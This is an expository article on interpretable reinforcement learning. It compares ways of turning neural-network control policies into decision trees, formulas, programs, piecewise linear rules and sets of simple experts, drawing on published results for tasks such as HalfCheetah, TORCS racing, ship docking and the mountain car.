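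A running robot visits only a small part of its state space, so a real tree can be far smaller than this, but it may still be too large to read. On HalfCheetah, Bastani and colleagues copied a PPO network that scored 4,189 into a tree that scored 4,014, a loss of 4%. The tree had 9,757 nodes, about 4,900 of them leaves. If each leaf stores a torque for each of six joints, the leaves alone hold more than 29,000 numbers. The tree is therefore probably larger than the original network, since a PPO actor of the usual size for such robots, with two layers of 64 units, has 5,702 parameters.

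A person can still trace any single action through about 13 questions if the tree is reasonably balanced. However, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* argues that deep VIPER trees are not simulatable. Putting a linear rule in each leaf, as in the pole-balancing proof, makes the tree much smaller but each leaf somewhat harder to read.

### Formulas made of simple terms

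Another option is to fit one formula to the whole policy. Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy-RL*, write the action as a sum

action = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + c_d f_d(s)

The engineer chooses a "dictionary" of functions f₁, f₂ and so on in advance, such as the inputs, their squares and their products. Only the coefficients then need fitting, which ordinary regression does quickly because the action depends on them linearly. To keep the formula short, the method deletes every term whose coefficient falls below a threshold, refits the remaining terms, and repeats.

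The first test was a pole that hangs from a cart and has to be swung up and balanced. The state has five numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and its angular velocity. The dictionary contained 55 terms: the 5 single inputs, 15 products of two inputs and 35 products of three. The network had 4,674 parameters.

Zolman and colleagues collected training states by running the network in an approximate model of the physics, which they had learned earlier and which took little compute to run. They added random noise to the resulting 5,000 states and recorded the network's average action in each. They then fitted 20 formulas to resampled versions of the data and averaged the coefficients. This is a form of cloning, but the noise adds states near the network's path that the copy might stray into, so it may provide some of the benefit of DAgger.

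Over 15 runs, the formula's median return was within about 1% of the network's. In a second experiment, the network was trained for too long and became unstable near the balancing point. A formula copied from this worse network balanced the pole steadily and had a median return about 20% higher. A cubic polynomial can't follow every sharp bend in the network's output, and the bends it smoothed away were probably faults. The formula also performed almost as well as the network on Swimmer.

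The polynomial formula did much worse at reducing the drag on a cylinder in flowing water, where the controller rotates the cylinder and observes only the lift force and its rate of change. The network cut drag by 8.7% and the formula by 3.7%. Once clipped to the permitted range, the network's output was nearly always full rotation one way or the other, with a very thin region of gentler rotation in between. The polynomial made that region too wide. Trees, unlike polynomials, handle abrupt switches easily and gradual slopes badly.

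Clipping also affected how Zolman and colleagues fitted the formulas. A network's raw output can exceed what a motor can deliver, so the simulator clips it to the motor's limits. If the training data are clipped at the same limits, the formula has to reproduce plateaus with sharp corners, which polynomials do poorly. They found that looser limits sometimes worked better, so they clipped the training actions to between −5 and 5 and applied the real limits only when the formula was in control. Removing the limits altogether risked making the polynomial needlessly complicated.

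A formula with 55 coefficients is certainly more readable than the network, but the method was supposed to find a short formula, and the fitted policies weren't sparse. The individual coefficients can also mislead. Because sin²θ + cos²θ = 1, we can add 10 to the coefficient of the cart's position x and subtract 10 from those of x sin²θ and x cos²θ without changing any action. A large coefficient on x therefore doesn't prove that position matters much. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit causes the same kind of ambiguity.

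The dictionary also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For Walker2d's 17 inputs, products of up to three factors give 1,139 terms per joint, or 6,834 coefficients for six joints. Unless most of these coefficients are zero, this approach is practical only for small systems or already compressed inputs.

### Programs that race cars

A program can switch between cases, as a tree does, and calculate a smooth response within each, as a formula does. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that steer and accelerate a car in the racing simulator TORCS from the readings of 29 sensors.

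There are far too many possible programs to search blindly, so an engineer first writes a "sketch" that fixes the program's general form. Here, the sketch allowed if-statements that switch between PID controllers, which are standard in control engineering. A PID controller compares a measurement with a target and adds together three terms, based on the current error, the recent total error and the error's rate of change.

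The search starts from programs that imitate a trained network, and picks the one with the highest reward. It then repeats these steps:

1. Drive a lap with the current program and record what the network would have done in each situation.
2. List programs with a similar structure, starting with the shorter ones.
3. Tune the constants in each program to match the network's recorded actions, and keep the closest match.
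4. Stop when the reward no longer improves.

The first step is the same idea as in DAgger. One of the resulting programs controls acceleration like this, where r is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1:

target = 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, otherwise 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − r) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous r − current r)

Anyone who knows PID control can read this program. It pushes the engine speed toward a steady value, slightly higher when the car is exactly in the middle of the track, and the large last term damps sudden changes. It uses only two of the 29 sensors.

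The table compares average lap times on two tracks, with several restricted versions of the search.

| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program from the full search | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a network to imitate | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
| Search without data from the program's own laps | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
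| Search without a sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. Without data from the program's own laps, the search never found a program that could finish, which is good evidence that plain cloning can fail badly in practice. The sketch was just as important, so much of the program's readability, and some of its skill, came from engineers who already knew that PID controllers suit this task.

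The programs did better than the network on unfamiliar tracks. Verma and colleagues tested each controller on two such tracks, four tracks in all. The programs completed all four, while the network crashed on every one. The programs also steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors used by the acceleration program failed half the time, the program covered 1,976 metres of CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, and the network covered 21. The programs' slower, gentler driving probably explains part of their advantage, so we can't credit it all to their form.

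Researchers can also prove facts about how a program will behave. For example, Verma and colleagues proved that when engine speed has barely changed over the last few steps, their program's acceleration command can't jump by more than 0.49 from one step to the next.

A language model can now supply the structure that Verma and colleagues had to sketch by hand. Kuang and colleagues' Atari programs were written without a network to copy, which avoids imperfect copying. But a language model's code, unlike a program built from a sketch, is not limited to a form that engineers already understand unless someone imposes that limit. Atari games also take discrete button presses, whereas a racing controller needs well-tuned constants such as 48.79. It might make sense to have the language model propose the structure and to set the constants by numerical search.

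### A single rule for the whole policy

Some methods go further and replace the network with one linear rule. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) does this with Shapley values, in an approach called SILVER. A Shapley value measures how much one input contributes to an output by averaging the change in the output when that input becomes known, over all combinations of the other inputs.

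The method calculates these contributions for states from 100 episodes and groups the states into one cluster per action. It then looks for states that lie midway between two clusters, where the policy is close to switching, and fits a straight boundary through them. For a DQN network that balances a pole on a cart, the boundary is where this expression equals zero:

−0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018

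Here x and ẋ are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent pushes one way when the expression is positive and the other way when it is negative. The constant adds a slight bias, so when the cart is still and centred, the policy switches direction with the pole leaning about one degree to one side instead of upright. The boundary for a PPO network has almost the same weights on the pole's angle and angular velocity but a much smaller weight on the cart's position, and its bias is under a tenth of a degree.

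These rules performed about as well as the networks, but balancing a pole on a cart is an easy test, since a VIPER tree with a single question also scored perfectly on a version of it. Fitting a line directly to the network's actions would be much simpler than calculating Shapley values first, so it would take results on a harder task to justify the extra work.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* fits a linear rule using the advantage of each action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than the network's usual behaviour in that state. Training pushes the copy towards actions with a high advantage, and a second term keeps its probabilities close to the network's. VIPER weights whole states, while this method also distinguishes between the wrong actions in a state, so it penalises a harmless deviation less than a disastrous one. It needs only a fixed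 set of recorded runs and can train without querying the network again.

The method has a lower bound on the copy's return, but the bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee. It multiplies the squared difference between the two policies by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this factor is 495,000, although the discounted return can't exceed 100. In practice, the researchers choose the balance between the two terms by hand.

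On a pendulum with 100 possible actions, many of which have the same effect, adding the advantage gave a higher and more consistent return than cloning alone. Copying a trading agent into a linear rule revealed a simple strategy: buy when traders are offering to buy more at the best price than they are offering to sell, and bet on a fall when the reverse is true. The strategy was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs.

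### A good copy can be a poor explanation

The trading rule illustrates the main objection to all these methods, which is that a copy can perform like the original without making decisions the same way. An analysis of the original agent, which was a set of tree models and not a neural network, found that most of its inputs were important, but the linear copy relied mainly on two. The copy may have captured what matters in the agent's behaviour, or it may have found a simpler way to make money, and either would be consistent with the similar profits.

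*Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar, Deb and colleagues, 2020) shows the gap between return and fidelity. The researchers copied a network for the three-action mountain car task into a tree with two questions, each testing a short formula. The tree reached the goal in 99.8% of episodes but disagreed with the network in about 8.1% of states.

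Whether this matters depends on where the tree and the network disagree. In part of the state space, the network's three actions were so mixed together that no simple boundary could separate them. If the choice of action there doesn't affect the outcome, an explanation that leaves it out may be better for most readers. But the tree won't help an investigator who wants to know why the network did something odd in one of those states.

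More seriously, a copy can add or remove faults. The toy Pong tree had a fault that the network didn't share, so an engineer who used the tree to inspect the network would have wrongly attributed that fault to the network. Zolman and colleagues' overtrained network was unstable but its formula was stable, so an engineer who read only the formula would have missed the instability.

High agreement is some protection against this, but it depends on which states we check. A copy that explains the network must agree with it in the states the network visits, including the rare ones, while a copy that replaces the network must choose good actions in the states the copy itself visits. Cloning trains on the states the network visits, and DAgger adds more and more of those the copy visits, so the best training data for a replacement aren't necessarily the best for an explanation. Even perfect agreement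 leaves some doubt about how the network works. If two joints always move together, a copy can rely on one joint angle while the network relies on the other.

The usual reply is to run the copy instead of the network. The copy then no longer has to match the network, and any proof about the copy applies to the machine it controls. Dhebar and colleagues keep one tree, fitted to the network's actions, as an explanation. For deployment, they prune that tree and retune its constants to improve its performance on the task, which makes it a better controller but may make it match the network less closely.

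This reply is convincing when the copy is both readable and good enough, as with the pole, the mountain car and toy Pong. In the car races, many engineers would accept laps that are 13% to 45% slower in exchange for a controller that works on unfamiliar tracks. The reply doesn't yet work for HalfCheetah, because the tree that came within 4% of the network has about 4,900 leaves.

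## Can the state space be divided into regions with one linear rule each?

The 4,900-leaf HalfCheetah tree was probably so large partly because each leaf held one fixed action. Linear rules can follow smooth changes with far fewer pieces, and one rule is enough for a region of any size if the policy is linear there. Suppose the right action is x² for x between 0 and 1, and we accept errors of up to 0.005. Fixed actions need 100 pieces, since each piece can cover a change of only 0.01 in the action. Linear rules need five, because the best line for a piece of width h is off by at most h²/8, which is 0.005 when h = 0.2.

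Linear rules are most useful when a policy is simple in most states and complex in a few. A ship in open water mostly has to head for the harbour, but next to the quay a small change in position can require quite different thrust. A single model accurate enough for the quay would be more complicated than open water requires. If the state space is instead divided into regions with one linear rule each, regions can be added only where one rule isn't enough. A ReLU network already consists of linear regions, but it has far too many to read, and training doesn't seem to concentrate them in the states the agent visits.

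### Trees with a linear rule in each leaf

A decision tree can divide the state space into regions by comparing one input with a threshold at each split. Each leaf covers one region and holds a weighted sum of the inputs instead of a fixed action. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) trained such trees to imitate DQN networks in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*. DQN chooses actions by their estimated values, Q, so they built one tree per action to reproduce these values.

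Each tree starts as a single leaf. While the trained network plays, the algorithm sends each new state to its leaf and adjusts the leaf's weights to bring its prediction closer to the network's Q estimate. When this no longer improves the fit enough, the algorithm splits the leaf at the threshold that leaves the least variation in Q on either side. The tree therefore grows only where a linear rule fits badly.

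| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, three actions | −126 | −150 | 453 |
| Cart pole | 176 | 148 | 416 |
| Flappy Bird, from images | 123 | 103 | 229 |

Linear leaves usually made trees smaller. Liu and colleagues also ran M5, an older tree-building algorithm, with and without linear leaves. Adding them reduced the average tree from 780 leaves to 240 on mountain car and from 615 to 155 on cart pole, but increased it from 226 to 413 on Flappy Bird, which has 6,400 input features.

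Even so, 453 leaves is a lot for the mountain car, where one linear score per action can be enough. The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues copied action values rather than actions. The value of pushing right changes as the car nears the goal, even across states where pushing right is always the best choice.

Small errors in copied values can also change the policy's choice, because it depends only on which value is highest. If pushing left is worth 96.0 and pushing right 95.5, an error of 1 in either estimate can reverse the choice. Green and Sheppard (2024) showed that this problem can be severe in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*. For each task, they saved two versions of a DQN agent that scored about the same but tolerated different amounts of noise in their value estimates.

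On cart pole, both versions balanced the pole for the full 500 steps. After pruning, the trees copied from the less tolerant version had a median value error of about 1.2 but kept the pole up for only 15 to 17 steps, fewer than the 21 for random actions. Trees copied from the more tolerant version had slightly larger errors but kept the pole up for 62 to 75 steps. Green and Sheppard suggest that the trees drive the system into states where the agent never learned a reliable policy, the problem DAgger was designed to fix.

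Their pruning method keeps the linear rule that each branching point had before it split, tests that rule on new data against the leaves below it, and deletes those leaves if the older rule predicts better. On the less tolerant cart pole agent, this cut the average tree from 121 leaves to 64 and made its value estimates more accurate, so about half the regions had been making those estimates worse.

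### Docking a ship

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) copied a policy's actions directly, on a harder task. In a simulation of Trondheim harbour, a ship has to reach its berth from up to 400 metres away without touching anything. Nine numbers describe the ship's position relative to the berth, its heading and speeds, and the nearest obstacle. The policy sets the force and angle of two rotating thrusters at the back and the sideways force of a third thruster at the front. It is a PPO network with two hidden layers of 400 ReLU units each and about 166,000 parameters.

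The copy was a tree with 681 leaves, each holding five linear rules, one per output. It crashed about 3% more often than the network. Gjærum and colleagues limited the number of leaves but not the depth, so the tree could grow deeper where the behaviour was more complicated. Some leaves were five splits below the root, and others were fifteen.

In a second paper, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) used knowledge of the task to guide the tree's splits. The tree had to split first on the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then on the nearest obstacle, and only then on speed, which roughly matches how a guidance system works. The table gives the average error as a share of each output's range.

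| Tree | Error in force, first rear thruster | Error in angle, first rear thruster |
|---|---|---|
| 467 leaves, free choice of questions | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| 100 leaves, ordered questions | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| 312 leaves, ordered questions | 2.1% | 1.4% |

The 100-leaf tree was more than twice as accurate as one with over four times as many leaves, so the position of the regions mattered more than their number. Small average errors weren't enough for safety. The network docked from one starting point with a route close to the harbour's edge, but all three trees failed to dock from there.

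The network is meant to steer the ship while the tree runs alongside it and explains its actions. For each action, the tree calculates how much each input contributed to the weighted sum in the current leaf. Gjærum and colleagues point out that this ignores the questions that led to the leaf, which also matter. A leaf whose rule is a constant gives no explanation. The tree's output can also change abruptly when the ship passes from one leaf to the next.

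They concede that all their trees are too large to be simulatable, although each part is readable on its own. With eight usable inputs, a constant and five outputs, each leaf holds 45 numbers, so even the 100-leaf tree has 4,500 coefficients. Saulières likewise says that linear model trees in general are interpretable only as far as their size allows.

### Cells around reference points

Deproost and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into regions by distance instead of by questions. Their method places reference points, called codewords, in the state space and gives each one its own linear rule. In any state, the rule of the nearest codeword applies. The states closest to one codeword form its Voronoi cell. On a map of post offices, for example, an office's Voronoi cell contains every address nearer to that office than to any other.

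The method starts with one codeword and one rule. In each round, a trained TD3 network completes an episode, and the algorithm fits each rule to the network's actions in its own cell. At regular intervals, it replays the latest episode and tracks the average squared error of the current cell's rule. If this average exceeds a threshold in a state that is far enough from the codeword, that state becomes a new codeword with an untrained rule. The algorithm also periodically compares neighbouring rules. If no weight or constant differs by more than a set amount, it deletes one of the two rules and its codeword. Towards the end of training, it stops changing the cells and only improves the rules.

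On the mountain car, the copies averaged 93.53 and the network 93.48. The best copy had 32 rules, many more than the task needs, probably in part because the threshold for splitting was strict. It was a mean squared error of 0.00001, or a typical force error of about 0.003. Merging may also have missed some near-duplicates because it treats all parameters alike. A difference of 1 in the velocity weight counts as large, but it changes the force by at most 0.07 because velocity never exceeds 0.07.

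The other test was SimpleGoal, in which an agent crosses a square to reach one corner and must avoid a pit in the middle. The network's average return was 16.6 and the copies' was 12.7. The median returns were closer, at 17.0 for the network and 15.4 for the copies, because about 13% of the copies' runs went very badly and pulled down their average. Those runs had an average return of −8.0, probably because the agent fell into the pit, which loses 10 points and ends the episode. Deproost and colleagues suggest that the copies needed more rules, or more complex ones, around the pit.

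The best copy's 13 cells were spread fairly evenly over the square, although the method was supposed to concentrate them around the pit's edge, which needs finer control than the open areas. With a strict error threshold, nearly every cell qualifies for splitting, so the minimum distance between codewords probably determined the layout more than the difficulty of the policy did.

### Using the critic to place new cells

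Splitting on error also ignores what a wrong action costs, which VIPER takes into account. In their 2026 paper, Deproost and colleagues therefore use the critic that TD3 trained alongside the policy. They first record 100 episodes of the network's states and actions, then repeat the following steps:

1. Fit each cell's linear rule to the network's actions in that cell.
2. In each cell, select the states that are more than a minimum distance from the codeword.
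3. Use the critic to estimate Q(s, a) for each of these states, where a is the action the linear rule would take, and keep the states with the lowest values.
4. Group these states into clusters and make the centre of each cluster a new codeword, up to a fixed limit per cell and per round.

A weakness of the third step is that a state can have a low value either because the rule acts badly there or because the situation is bad whatever the agent does. Suppose the network's action has a value of 20 and the rule's action 19.5 in one state, and 90 and 60 in another. The algorithm picks the first state before the second, although the rule loses only 0.5 in the first and 30 in the second. Ranking states by the difference between the two values would avoid this, and both values can be computed with the critic. VIPER's weighting is closer to this approach because it also uses a difference of values.

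Deproost and colleagues compared their method with a version that places new codewords at random. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Task | Inputs | Network's return | Return with critic | Rules with critic | Return with random placement | Rules with random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 2 | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
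| LunarLander | 8 | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

On the first three tasks, the critic mainly made the policy shorter. Random placement used about two to three times as many rules and scored slightly higher on the mountain car and LunarLander, though the LunarLander difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Someone who wants to read the policy would probably accept losing one point to have only six rules. On BipedalWalker, the critic made the policy both shorter and better, so adding rules evidently doesn't make up for placing them poorly.

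The experiment can't show how much of this is due to the critic. The full method places codewords at the centres of clusters, so clustering may also have helped it beat random placement. On the mountain car, the critic excludes only the highest-valued 20% of candidate states in the third step. A clearer test would cluster randomly chosen states and compare policies with equal numbers of rules.

### Three rules for the mountain car

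With a larger minimum distance between codewords, one run on the mountain car produced only three rules, including the one for the valley bottom described above.

| | Left rule | Middle rule | Right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of codeword | −0.880 | −0.573 | −0.175 |
| Velocity of codeword | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Weight on position | −8.972 | −1.846 | 0 |
| Weight on velocity | 30.034 | 39.945 | 0 |
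| Constant | −6.660 | −1.567 | 1 |

The paper gives the position of the right rule's codeword as −175. This must be missing a decimal point, since the car can't go further left than −1.2. A value of −0.175 also fits the published run, in which the third rule takes over at about x = −0.31.

Positions vary far more than velocities, so distance depends almost entirely on position. The cells are therefore three nearly vertical strips, with borders at about x = −0.73 and x = −0.37.

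At x = −0.55, the middle rule applies a force of −0.55 (left) to a car at rest and 0.65 (right) to a car moving right at 0.03. The force changes direction at a rightward speed of about 0.014. The rule therefore pushes the car the way it is already moving, but pushes it left if it is nearly still.

The left rule determines when the run-up ends. Its weight on position is much larger, so every 0.1 further up the left slope adds about 0.9 to the force towards the right. In the published run, the force switches from left to right at about x = −0.83, while the car is still moving left. The car turns round, speeds up downhill and re-enters the middle strip at a speed of more than 0.02. The middle rule, which had pushed it left on the way up, now pushes it right. In the right strip, the controller applies full force to the right.

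We can also use the rules to work out what happens from a start that training didn't cover. If the car starts at rest at x = −0.2, on the right slope, the third rule applies full force to the right. This adds 0.0015 to the velocity, but gravity subtracts about 0.0021, so the car slides left. It is still moving left when it reaches the middle strip, so the second rule pushes it left and the usual run-up begins.

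In a ReLU network, neighbouring linear rules always give the same output where they meet, but rules for Voronoi regions may not. If the car crosses the right-hand border at a speed of 0.045, the force changes from 0.93 to 1, which hardly matters, but if the car is standing still at the border, the force jumps from −0.88 to 1. A reader who looked only at the three formulas could easily miss this jump.

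### Do harder tasks need more regions?

The number of rules rises from about six on the mountain car to 56 on LunarLander and 117 on BipedalWalker. Each rule also gets longer. A rule and its codeword take five numbers on the mountain car, 26 on LunarLander (eight inputs and two outputs), and 124 on BipedalWalker (24 inputs and four outputs). The whole policy therefore grows from about 30 numbers to about 1,450 and then to about 14,500. A network with two 256-unit layers would have 73,220 parameters on BipedalWalker, so the policy is a fifth of that size, but the return has fallen by 28%.

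Some evidence suggests that the extra cells are where the task is hard. On LunarLander, small cells cluster near the height where the craft begins its descent and again near the ground. BipedalWalker's codewords cluster around certain forward speeds, but Deproost and colleagues admit that this is hard to interpret because 22 other variables could be responsible.

However, these counts depend heavily on the method and its settings, which Deproost and colleagues tuned by hand for each task. Lowering the minimum distance on SimpleGoal from 0.6 to 0.3 raised the number of regions from three to nine. The mountain car task took three, six or 32 rules in different experiments. So the number of rules isn't a reliable measure of how complex a policy is.

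On LunarLander, for example, the TD3 network scored 161.8, so the 56 rules copy a policy that falls short of the 200 needed to solve the task. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes a decision tree with a linear rule at each leaf, trained directly on reward instead of copying a network. With eight leaves and 165 parameters, it averaged 300.5, while a network with 68,610 parameters averaged 298.5. Copying the much worse TD3 policy took seven times as many rules, perhaps because a copy has to reproduce the network's irregularities as well as its skill.

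The leaves of such a tree can be very short. When the researchers allowed each linear rule only two of the eight inputs, the tree had 101 numbers and scored 258. With one input per rule, it had 69 numbers and scored 190, just below the threshold. In one of its leaves, which covers states where the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the craft's angular velocity is positive, the outputs are

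main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2

side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5

An engineer can check both the rule and the conditions for using it.

### Can anyone read 117 rules?

Each BipedalWalker rule is a set of four weighted sums with 96 multiplications in total, which is tedious but possible for a reader to work out. Finding the right rule takes about 30 times as much multiplication as applying it, because the reader has to compare the current state with 117 codewords on 24 variables. That means 2,808 subtractions and as many squarings. A computer can speed up the search with an index, but that doesn't help anyone understand the result.

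The shape of a cell is no easier to describe. A state s is closer to codeword c than to codeword d when

2(d − c) · s ≤ |d|² − |c|²

where the dot stands for a weighted sum over all the variables, and |c|² is the sum of the squares of c's coordinates. With 117 codewords, each cell has up to 116 such conditions, and each condition can involve all 24 variables. Many will be redundant, but the rest won't reduce to something like "the left foot is on the ground". Deproost and colleagues accept in both papers that the borders are hard to interpret, and in 2025 they recommended that later versions define regions along the axes of the state space, as trees do. Trees have a drawback of their own here, since they can only approximate a slanted border with a staircase of questions and may need more regions as a result.

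Distance also becomes less informative as the number of variables grows. For pairs of random points in a square, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 84% of the average. In a cube with 24 dimensions, it is only 24%, so most points are roughly equally far apart and the nearest one differs less from the rest. A walking robot's states aren't spread randomly over a cube, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

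Distance also gives no special weight to the variables that matter. Two of BipedalWalker's inputs show whether each foot is touching the ground, as 0 or 1. A state that matches the current one except that a foot has left the ground is at a distance of 1. A state with the same contacts but a difference of 0.25 in each of the other 22 inputs is at a distance of about 1.17. The first therefore counts as more similar, even though losing contact with the ground may require a completely different action. Deproost and colleagues raise the same concern about states that agree on every variable but one.

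Experiments with readers used much smaller models, so they don't settle the matter. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, 34 people calculated the outputs of trees and neural networks by hand. On a highway-driving task, they were more accurate and faster with the tree, and rated it more interpretable. Writing the same tree as a paragraph made no significant difference. But the paper's trees for that task had at most eight leaves.

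In Lipton's terms, the 117-rule walker is not simulatable, and it is only partly decomposable because its weights have meanings but most of its borders don't. A reader may not need all 117 rules, because walking is repetitive. If a normal stride passes through the same ten cells each time, someone could study those ten rules in order and consult the rest only to understand stumbles and unusual starts. Deproost and colleagues don't report how often the walker uses each rule, although this would be easy to count.

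## Can a controller be trained as a set of simple experts?

Deproost and colleagues fitted their 117 walking rules to a trained network. An engineer can also skip the network and train a small set of simple rules directly on the reward.

Such a controller consists of several sub-policies, usually called experts, and a router. Each expert calculates an action with a short rule, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, and the router uses the current state to select which expert acts. The experts and router together replace the actor in a standard algorithm such as SAC or PPO. The critic can remain a full-size neural network, since the engineer discards it after training.

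Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, give two reasons to prefer training a simple policy directly to copying a network. A copy's small mistakes add up over an episode. A simple policy may also need a different strategy from a complicated one. For example, it may be able to crawl but not run, and it won't learn to crawl by imitating a network that runs. Direct training also avoids the need to check how closely the policy matches a network, but the resulting rules can't explain a network already in use.

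Wabartha and Pineau tried both copying and direct training on Cheetah run. Their 32-unit copies of a SAC network failed, and further training on states the copies themselves had reached didn't help. A controller with eight linear rules, trained directly, earned a return of over 800. But the comparison is biased towards direct training, because the router that chose among the eight rules was a far larger network than any of the copies.

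### Experts tied to example states

In Akrour and colleagues' design, each expert is a fixed action attached to an example state, such as a pose of the robot. The closer the current state is to the example, the more that expert's action counts:

wᵢ = cᵢ × exp(−τ × |s − sᵢ|²)

share of expert i = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_K + 1)

Here s is the current state, sᵢ is the example state, cᵢ is a learned importance, τ sets how quickly influence fades with distance, and K is the number of experts. The robot's action is the average of the experts' actions, weighted by these shares. The 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of doing nothing. If the robot is in one expert's example state and far from all the others, an importance of 1 gives that expert half the control, and an importance of 9 gives it 90%. If the robot is far from every example state, all the shares are close to zero, so an engineer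 can see that the state is unfamiliar.

The example states must be states that the robot has actually visited. This complicates training, because selecting states from a list can't be done with gradients alone. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of update. One uses gradients to adjust the actions and importances, which are numbers. The other tries replacing some example states with other recorded ones, favouring sets in which most states are close to one example and far from the rest.

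Akrour and colleagues tested the method on four robots in the PyBullet simulator and three smaller tasks, with 25 runs of each. Ten experts were enough for the hopper, the half-cheetah and the ant to move properly, but the two-legged walker only learned to stay upright, even with 40. On the ant, each expert has 28 numbers for its example state, eight for its action and one for its importance. The experts share another eight numbers that set the randomness of exploration, so ten experts take 378 numbers in total, compared with 6,544 for the neural network. The method beat PPO's network on five of the seven tasks and TRPO's on two when it used the largest number of experts, but it lost to both networks on all seven when it used the smallest.

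To see what an expert does, the researchers placed the robot in that expert's example state and applied the expert's action for five steps. Three of the hopper's ten experts accounted for its gait. One pushes off from the ground, the next turns the ankle until the foot is parallel to the floor, and the last handles the landing. Yet controllers trained with only about three experts never learned to hop forward. The extra experts seem to have helped with learning more than with control, as extra units do in a neural network.

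Akrour and colleagues also tested whether the example states need to be real ones. They kept the same formula but let PPO and TRPO adjust the examples freely with gradient updates. Once they added a constraint that kept the agent exploring, at least one of these versions outscored the original method on every robot. But some of the examples became impossible poses, with body parts passing through each other, and the experts' actions bore no visible relation to the gait. Both kinds of controller have the same form and the same number of parameters, so judging readability by parameter count would miss this difference.

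### One linear rule at a time

Blending has a drawback for readers, since several experts may contribute to an action at once. Wabartha and Pineau's HyperCombinator lets only one sub-policy act at each step, and makes each sub-policy a linear rule:

π(x) = μ(⟨θ(a(x)), x⟩)

The router a(x) outputs a list with a 1 for the chosen rule and a 0 for every other rule. θ looks up the chosen rule's weights, ⟨ , ⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs x, and μ squashes the result into the permitted range. All the rules share one set of constants.

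A hard choice is difficult to train because a tiny change in the router's scores usually doesn't change the choice, so the gradient is zero. The HyperCombinator therefore uses a Gumbel-Softmax layer, which adds random noise to the scores and turns them into probabilities. The forward calculation uses the hard choice, but the gradient is computed as if the router had output the smooth probabilities. The layer adds noise only during updates to the actor. When the agent acts, the router picks the rule with the highest score.

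Training can also collapse, so that the router sends every state to the same rule and the controller becomes a single linear policy. To discourage this, Wabartha and Pineau reward the router for spreading its choices over each batch of states. They measure the spread by its entropy, which is 0 if the router always picks the same rule and about 2.08 if it uses eight rules equally often.

They list six properties that a readable controller of this type should have:

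1. A person can easily follow how a sub-policy turns the inputs into an action.
2. A person can easily follow how the router chooses a sub-policy.
3. Only one sub-policy acts at each step, during training as well as afterwards.
4. A person can compare the chosen sub-policy with the alternatives.
5. Each sub-policy also applies to similar states.
6. A person can justify how each input causally affects success at the task.

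By their own assessment, the HyperCombinator lacks the second and the sixth.

The restriction lowers performance only slightly. Across the DeepMind Control tasks, the normalised score was 0.81 with eight rules, 0.85 with 64 and 0.87 with SAC's usual network. The eight-rule version was at most 3% worse than SAC on 57% of the tasks. On one walking task, four rules were enough for a return above 900 out of 1,000. Performance improved with more rules up to 128 but was worse with 256 than with 128, perhaps because it is harder to learn how to chain so many rules.

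These scores come from a million steps of training. In longer runs on four tasks, the HyperCombinator often learned faster at first, but SAC later caught up with it or overtook it. On Cheetah run, the eight-rule version led for about the first million steps and then fell behind. The gap between 0.81 and 0.87 may therefore be somewhat wider with longer training.

An ordinary SAC network uses about 950 linear rules in one run of the Cheetah task, but the cheetah can run well without hundreds of different rules. When Wabartha and Pineau shrank the network, it needed at least 200 rules per run to reach a return of 700, while the HyperCombinator got a higher return with eight. This doesn't prove that the network's 950 rules fall into eight groups, because the two controllers may make the cheetah run in different ways.

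There are so few rules that a plot can show which one acts at each step. On Cheetah run, the plot shows the controller using one rule for several steps, switching to the next, and repeating the cycle with each stride. In a maze, a four-legged robot alternated between two rules to walk straight and between two others to turn. The robot also used the turning rules at the start of one run, and a video showed that it had begun facing the wrong way.

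Individual rules can be informative too. On a task where a cart has to swing a pole up and balance it, one rule does most of the balancing. It has a negative weight on the cart's velocity, which slows the cart down. It also has a large positive weight on an input that measures the pole's tilt, so when the pole leans right, the cart moves right to get back under it. Two of the other rules are almost identical, so eight rules were probably more than this task needed.

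### The router can hide the difficult part

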